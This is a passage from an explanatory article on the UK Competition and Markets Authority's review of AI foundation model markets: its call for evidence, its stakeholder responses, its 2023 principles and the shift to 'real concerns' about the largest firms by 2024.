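The CMA excluded these issues because it considered the government or other authorities better placed to deal with them. This is convincing for most of the list. The Information Commissioner's Office already enforced data protection law, for instance, and a competition authority has no special knowledge of how to align an AI system. The third exclusion also limited which false information the CMA would consider. For example, the review covered a chatbot misdescribing a washing machine to a shopper, but not one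 spreading a rumour about a politician.

The reason is less convincing for chips. Export controls are a matter for governments, but competition authorities are responsible for examining whether a few suppliers dominate a market. Chips also provide the computing power that the CMA had listed among its possible barriers to entry. The CMA ruled out only a "detailed" assessment, so it could still consider chips briefly, and a four-month review could hardly have covered the world's chip industry as well. By April 2024 chips had "come into sharp focus" in the same programme of work, according to Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again*.

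Copyright was also hard to separate from competition. If developers have to pay for the text and images they train on, a rich company can afford this more easily than a start-up, but without payment, publishers may lose income to products built from their own work. The CMA could study access to data as a barrier to entry, but it left others to decide whether the law requires developers to pay.

UKTN missed these limits when it reported that safety, security, copyright, privacy and human rights were key areas of focus for the review. In the foreword, Cardell and Bokkerink had named very similar issues as ones that other regulators and the government were considering.

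### The call for evidence

The CMA asked for submissions by 2 June 2023, just over four weeks after the launch. It had allowed eight weeks for comments on its algorithms paper in 2021. Gareth Mills, a lawyer at Charles Russell Speechlys, told UKTN that the short deadline showed the CMA wanted to move quickly before "setting out the rules" for the technology. However, the CMA had no power to set rules through this review.

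Anyone could respond by email. The CMA did not provide a list of questions. It asked people to describe their background and interest in the subject, give their contact details, and say whether it could follow up with them. The open format made it easy for a small company or an academic to respond, but it could also make the answers hard to compare.

The CMA did not intend to rely on whoever happened to write in. It would review existing research, hold one-to-one meetings and send short information requests to selected organisations and people. Its list included:

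- company and university laboratories that develop foundation models
- software developers and academic researchers
- suppliers of computing power and data, including the leading technology firms
- customers and investors.

This mix mattered because each group had its own interests. A large developer might play down barriers to entry, while a start-up might exaggerate them. Investors and customers could help the CMA check both accounts if enough chose to respond.

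An annex explained that the CMA would use the information for its report, but could also use it to enforce competition or consumer law, or pass it to another regulator. The law firm Cooley warned clients about enforcement in *UK CMA Launches Initial Review Which Could Help Shape Nation’s AI Sector* (2023). A company therefore had to consider whether describing its own contracts might help start a case against it, while a company with a complaint about a supplier had an incentive to respond.

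Respondents could ask the CMA to keep material confidential if they gave reasons. Before publishing or sharing anything, the CMA had to consider leaving out private details and commercial information that could cause significant harm. It could also remove names and figures or combine several answers. But under the Freedom of Information Act, it might still have to disclose what someone had sent, or the fact that they had sent something, unless an exemption applied.

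The CMA did not plan to publish summaries of the evidence on its website, although it might include some of the evidence in the report. In 2021, by contrast, it had published a separate *Summary of responses to algorithms paper*. Keeping the evidence private may have encouraged companies to be frank, which matters more when responses are voluntary. It also made the findings harder to check, which was in some tension with the aim of a "shared" understanding. Readers of the report would not necessarily know how many developers had complained about access to computing power, or which arguments the CMA had heard and rejected.

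The CMA promised to publish a short report in early September 2023. The findings would inform how it carried out the government's approach to AI regulation, including any recommendations to the government or other regulators and any guidance for developers, businesses and users. They would also help it decide whether to look further into any particular issue. Cooley thought further work could mean a longer market investigation, but the CMA did not commit to any further step.

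## Responses to the call for evidence, and what became of the aims

Most of the people who commented on the review in May 2023 approved of it, but they expected different things from it. One lawyer called it a "pre-warning" to the industry, which went further than anything in the launch document. Other lawyers also thought a report might be only the start. Cooley raised the possibility of a formal investigation, as did Angelique Bret of Pinsent Masons in the firm's *CMA announces new review of UK AI market*. In Silicon UK's *UK’s CMA Launches Review Of AI Market*, Verity Egerton-Doyle of Linklaters said more specifically that she expected the Digital Markets Unit to use the work when deciding which firms had strategic market status and what rules to set for them.

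Andrew Bennett of the investment firm Form Ventures told UKTN that a regulator that understood AI early might give companies clearer rules and be less likely to overreach later. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, hoped the review would help correct a "competitive imbalance" and large firms' lack of disclosure about their data and models, according to The Next Web's *UK competition watchdog probes AI market amid safety concerns* (2023).

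The advertising executive Sir Martin Sorrell was more doubtful, arguing in BBC News' *AI investigated in UK over fears of domination* that AI costs so much to develop that restricting the biggest companies would also restrict progress. His objection applies to possible remedies, which the review could not impose. Katherine Kirrage of the law firm Osborne Clarke worried about coordination. In City AM's *UK antitrust agency probes AI market as calls for regulation grow louder*, she called British AI regulation a "jigsaw" with many pieces, because the government had left it to existing regulators.

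### Two published responses

At least two organisations published their submissions to the CMA. One thought competition was healthy and the other thought it was unlikely to develop without help, but they agreed that a national regulator could do little to control a global market.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, was optimistic. In its *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority on AI Foundation Models*, Kir Nuthi and Daniel Castro praised the CMA for looking into the subject but urged it to "go slow, not act now". They compared the review to investigating search engines in 1996, when AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and Infoseek were popular. Rules written around those four would have targeted companies that did not go on to dominate search.

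The comparison only partly supports their case. The early leaders did fall away, but Google replaced them and became so dominant that the European Commission took action against it. The history of search is therefore a good reason not to write rules for particular companies too soon, but a weaker reason not to study what might keep newcomers out.

Nuthi and Castro also pointed to the number and variety of models. Google, Anthropic and Meta all had language models, other developers made models for images, music or computer code, and a recent review had found 80 for clinical use alone. Developers could compete on accuracy, speed, cost or openness. Nuthi and Castro wanted the CMA to intervene only if it found evidence of harm to economic welfare, because they thought reputation and the threat of lawsuits already gave companies strong reasons to be careful. They also opposed any rule that models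 must be able to explain their decisions, because they thought it could leave the UK with worse models.

However, a count of models can overstate how much choice a customer has. A model trained on hospital records is no use to a company that sells accounting software. The CMA made a similar point in September 2023, when it cited an estimate of about 160 foundation models but noted that not all were in use or earning money.

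The other response came from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, a publicly funded academic group, and was dated 2 June 2023, the day of the deadline. The six-author response described robust competition as unlikely under current conditions, because only a few international companies could afford the computing power. It identified open-source software as one way for smaller organisations to enter the market, but said a truly competitive market would probably need some intervention on the cost of training and maintaining models.

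The TAS Hub thought that renting a model would not solve the problem. If a start-up built a legal research tool on a large developer's model, for example, the developer could see how heavily the tool's customers used the model. If business was good, the developer could launch a rival tool, with the advantage of inside knowledge of the model and its training data. The TAS Hub based this argument on the behaviour of earlier digital platforms and gave no example of an AI developer doing it. It still wanted a code of conduct quickly, because it thought remedies after the event would be worse.

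Like the White Paper, the TAS Hub warned that one flawed model could disrupt many products, which it called "common mode failure". It wanted the Digital Markets Unit to have more funding and the power to make developers disclose information about their data, computing power and performance, and perhaps to test models before and after release.

### The work behind the report

The review was a small project. Will Hayter (2023), a senior director in the Digital Markets Unit, told a House of Lords committee that October that 15 to 20 people had contributed, equivalent to about ten working full time for four months. The CMA had no staff who specialised in AI governance, so it assembled a team of lawyers, economists, technologists and policy officials, as it does for most projects. Outside specialists from its Digital Experts Panel also contributed.

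The CMA engaged with more than 70 stakeholders, including developers, businesses that used their models, consumer and industry organisations, and academics. This figure covers everyone the CMA engaged with, so it does not show how many sent written responses to the call for evidence.

The CMA had not planned to publish the evidence, so outsiders have to rely largely on its account of what developers and consumer groups told it. For example, the CMA wrote that it had "heard" that developers might run out of freely available training data, and that some had begun to use private sources such as academic journals. Both points matter a great deal to a start-up with no data of its own, but readers cannot tell from this wording whether a start-up or a company with data to sell made them.

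Hayter told the committee that companies' descriptions of their training data were often not detailed enough, and that access to their internal systems was hard to get. Even in a formal case, the CMA could not make a company enter particular prompts into its AI system and hand over the results.

### The September 2023 report

The CMA published its report on 18 September 2023, slightly later than the early September date it had promised. The planned "short report" ran to more than 120 pages, and the CMA issued a separate short version.

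Its first aim had been to understand how the markets could evolve. For each of its three themes, the CMA described a range of outcomes, from good to worrying. In a good outcome for the development of models, several independent companies would compete to make the best ones, newcomers could get the data and computing power they needed, and some models would remain open for others to build on. In a worrying one, a handful of firms would control those inputs, keep their models closed and charge unfair prices. The CMA thought the result would depend on four things:

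- whether developers would come to need private data
- whether models would have to keep getting larger
- whether large technology firms and early entrants had a lasting advantage
- whether good open-source models would survive.

The CMA did not estimate how likely each outcome was, and added in a footnote that possibly none of them would happen. In *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, Cowen, Yakhno and Russell found the report frustratingly indecisive and thought recent evidence already pointed towards monopoly. The range of outcomes was too wide to be of much use as a forecast, but the CMA had promised only an early understanding of what could happen, and by that standard it met its first aim.

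The review also met its second aim, to identify opportunities and risks. The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* listed better products, lower prices and new challengers to established firms among the benefits. The risks included false information, AI-enabled fraud and a few firms using the models to entrench their power.

The third aim was a set of principles, and the CMA proposed seven:

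- Accountability: developers, and the businesses that use their models, answer for what the models tell consumers.
- Access: developers can get the inputs they need without unnecessary restrictions.
- Diversity: a range of business models survives, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses have enough options to decide how to use foundation models.
- Flexibility: customers can switch between models or use several at once.
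- Fair dealing: firms do not shut out rivals, for example by favouring their own products or forcing customers to buy several together.
- Transparency: consumers and businesses know the risks and limits of what a model produces.

These partly addressed the two published responses. The Center for Data Innovation got a report that imposed no requirements, and a transparency principle that covered information about a model's limits rather than an explanation of every decision. But the CMA did not go slow or wait for evidence of harm. When the report came out, Cardell said the CMA should be at the forefront of thinking about such fast-moving markets "rather than waiting for problems to emerge".

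The principle of fair dealing partly covered the TAS Hub's concern about developers competing with their own customers. The review had no power to impose the code of conduct or compulsory disclosure that the TAS Hub wanted. The TAS Hub had also complained that developers might already have breached copyright and people's rights over their personal data, but the CMA had excluded both subjects from the start. The overlap between the responses and the report does not prove that either response influenced it, since the CMA had already raised restricted access and misleading information in its launch document.

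### From "curious" to "real concerns"

The CMA then consulted again. According to its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), it met more than 30 stakeholders to discuss the report and the principles, held a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, and spoke to about 20 stakeholders in a final round in 2024. This time it published a report setting out the feedback on each principle. That brought it closer to the "shared" understanding it had promised, although the feedback came after it had drafted the principles.

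The CMA confirmed six final principles in April 2024. Flexibility was no longer a separate principle. The change was probably minor, because choice remained a principle, and a business that cannot switch suppliers does not have much choice.

Cardell's tone changed more than the principles did. In Washington on 11 April she said that when the work began "we were curious", but that the CMA now had "real concerns". It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. It feared that firms that controlled chips, data or computing power might withhold them from rivals, that powerful firms might use their existing products to steer customers towards their own AI, and that partnerships might strengthen both that control and that market power.

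Linklaters called this a significant change in tone from a report that had aimed to "guide not force". The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, criticised the change in an article on its website, noting that in September the CMA had been upbeat about "vibrant competition" and about models that could quickly become obsolete.

Competition had meanwhile become stronger in some ways. The CMA reported that developers had released more than 120 new models between September and March, and that Google and Anthropic both claimed their models had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on a range of tests. But Anthropic, an apparent challenger, had taken investment from Google and used its cloud. Customers could therefore have more models to choose from while the same few companies financed and hosted them.

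The CMA had already observed in September 2023 that many firms operated at more than one stage of the supply chain, and had promised to watch the partnerships closely. Its concerns in April 2024 were therefore a shift towards the more worrying possibilities it had described, rather than a complete reversal.

The CMA also now asked stakeholders about chips, which it had declined to examine in detail in 2023. It warned that sectors such as finance and healthcare might depend too heavily on a handful of firms, a risk similar to the common mode failure that the TAS Hub had described.

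By then, the review had led to regulatory work as well as research. The CMA was examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under its merger powers, had included foundation models in its investigation of cloud computing, and planned to consider AI when it chose its first targets under the new digital markets law. A guest article in UKTN, *Over-regulating Big Tech is a risk to British AI startups* (2024), warned that too much regulation could hurt the small companies it was supposed to help.

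The principles still had no legal force. The CMA could formally meet its third aim by publishing them, but the stated purpose of that aim was to keep innovation going and pass the benefits on to people and businesses. By Cardell's account in April 2024, that outcome was in doubt.

### The review's place in 2025 and 2026

The timetable on the review's web page ends in April 2024. The CMA says there that it is still monitoring AI markets, is "embedding this work and insight" across everything it does, and may publish further updates. It says the monitoring covers investment, productivity and growth as well as competition and consumers.

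By then, the CMA was emphasising growth more in its public statements. In *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI*, a speech at a *Financial Times* event in November 2024, Cardell (2024) discussed AI largely in terms of what competition could contribute to the government's "growth mission". The CMA's interim chair, Doug Gurr, wrote in its *Annual Plan 2025 to 2026* that its direction was closely aligned with the government's latest instructions.

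Developers were still discussing the principles in 2025. In February 2025 Meta, working with the consultancy Accenture, published *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* as part of Open Loop, a Meta programme that collects feedback from companies and experts on new or existing policies. Meta had a direct interest in how the CMA used the principles, because it was one of the six firms the CMA had worried about in 2024.

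The CMA has also used its new digital markets powers to designate Google as having strategic market status in general search and search advertising, and on 28 January 2026 it proposed rules on publishers, fair ranking and user choice, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Consultation On Proposed Google Conduct Requirements*. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, welcomed the proposed rule on publishers. The CMA had left effects on publishers out of its 2023 review. The designation covers Google's position in search rather than in foundation models, so it only partly fits Egerton-Doyle's prediction.

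A CMA research paper on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user, draws on the review more directly. The CMA refers to the foundation model principles, particularly transparency and accountability, when discussing how consumer law applies to agents.
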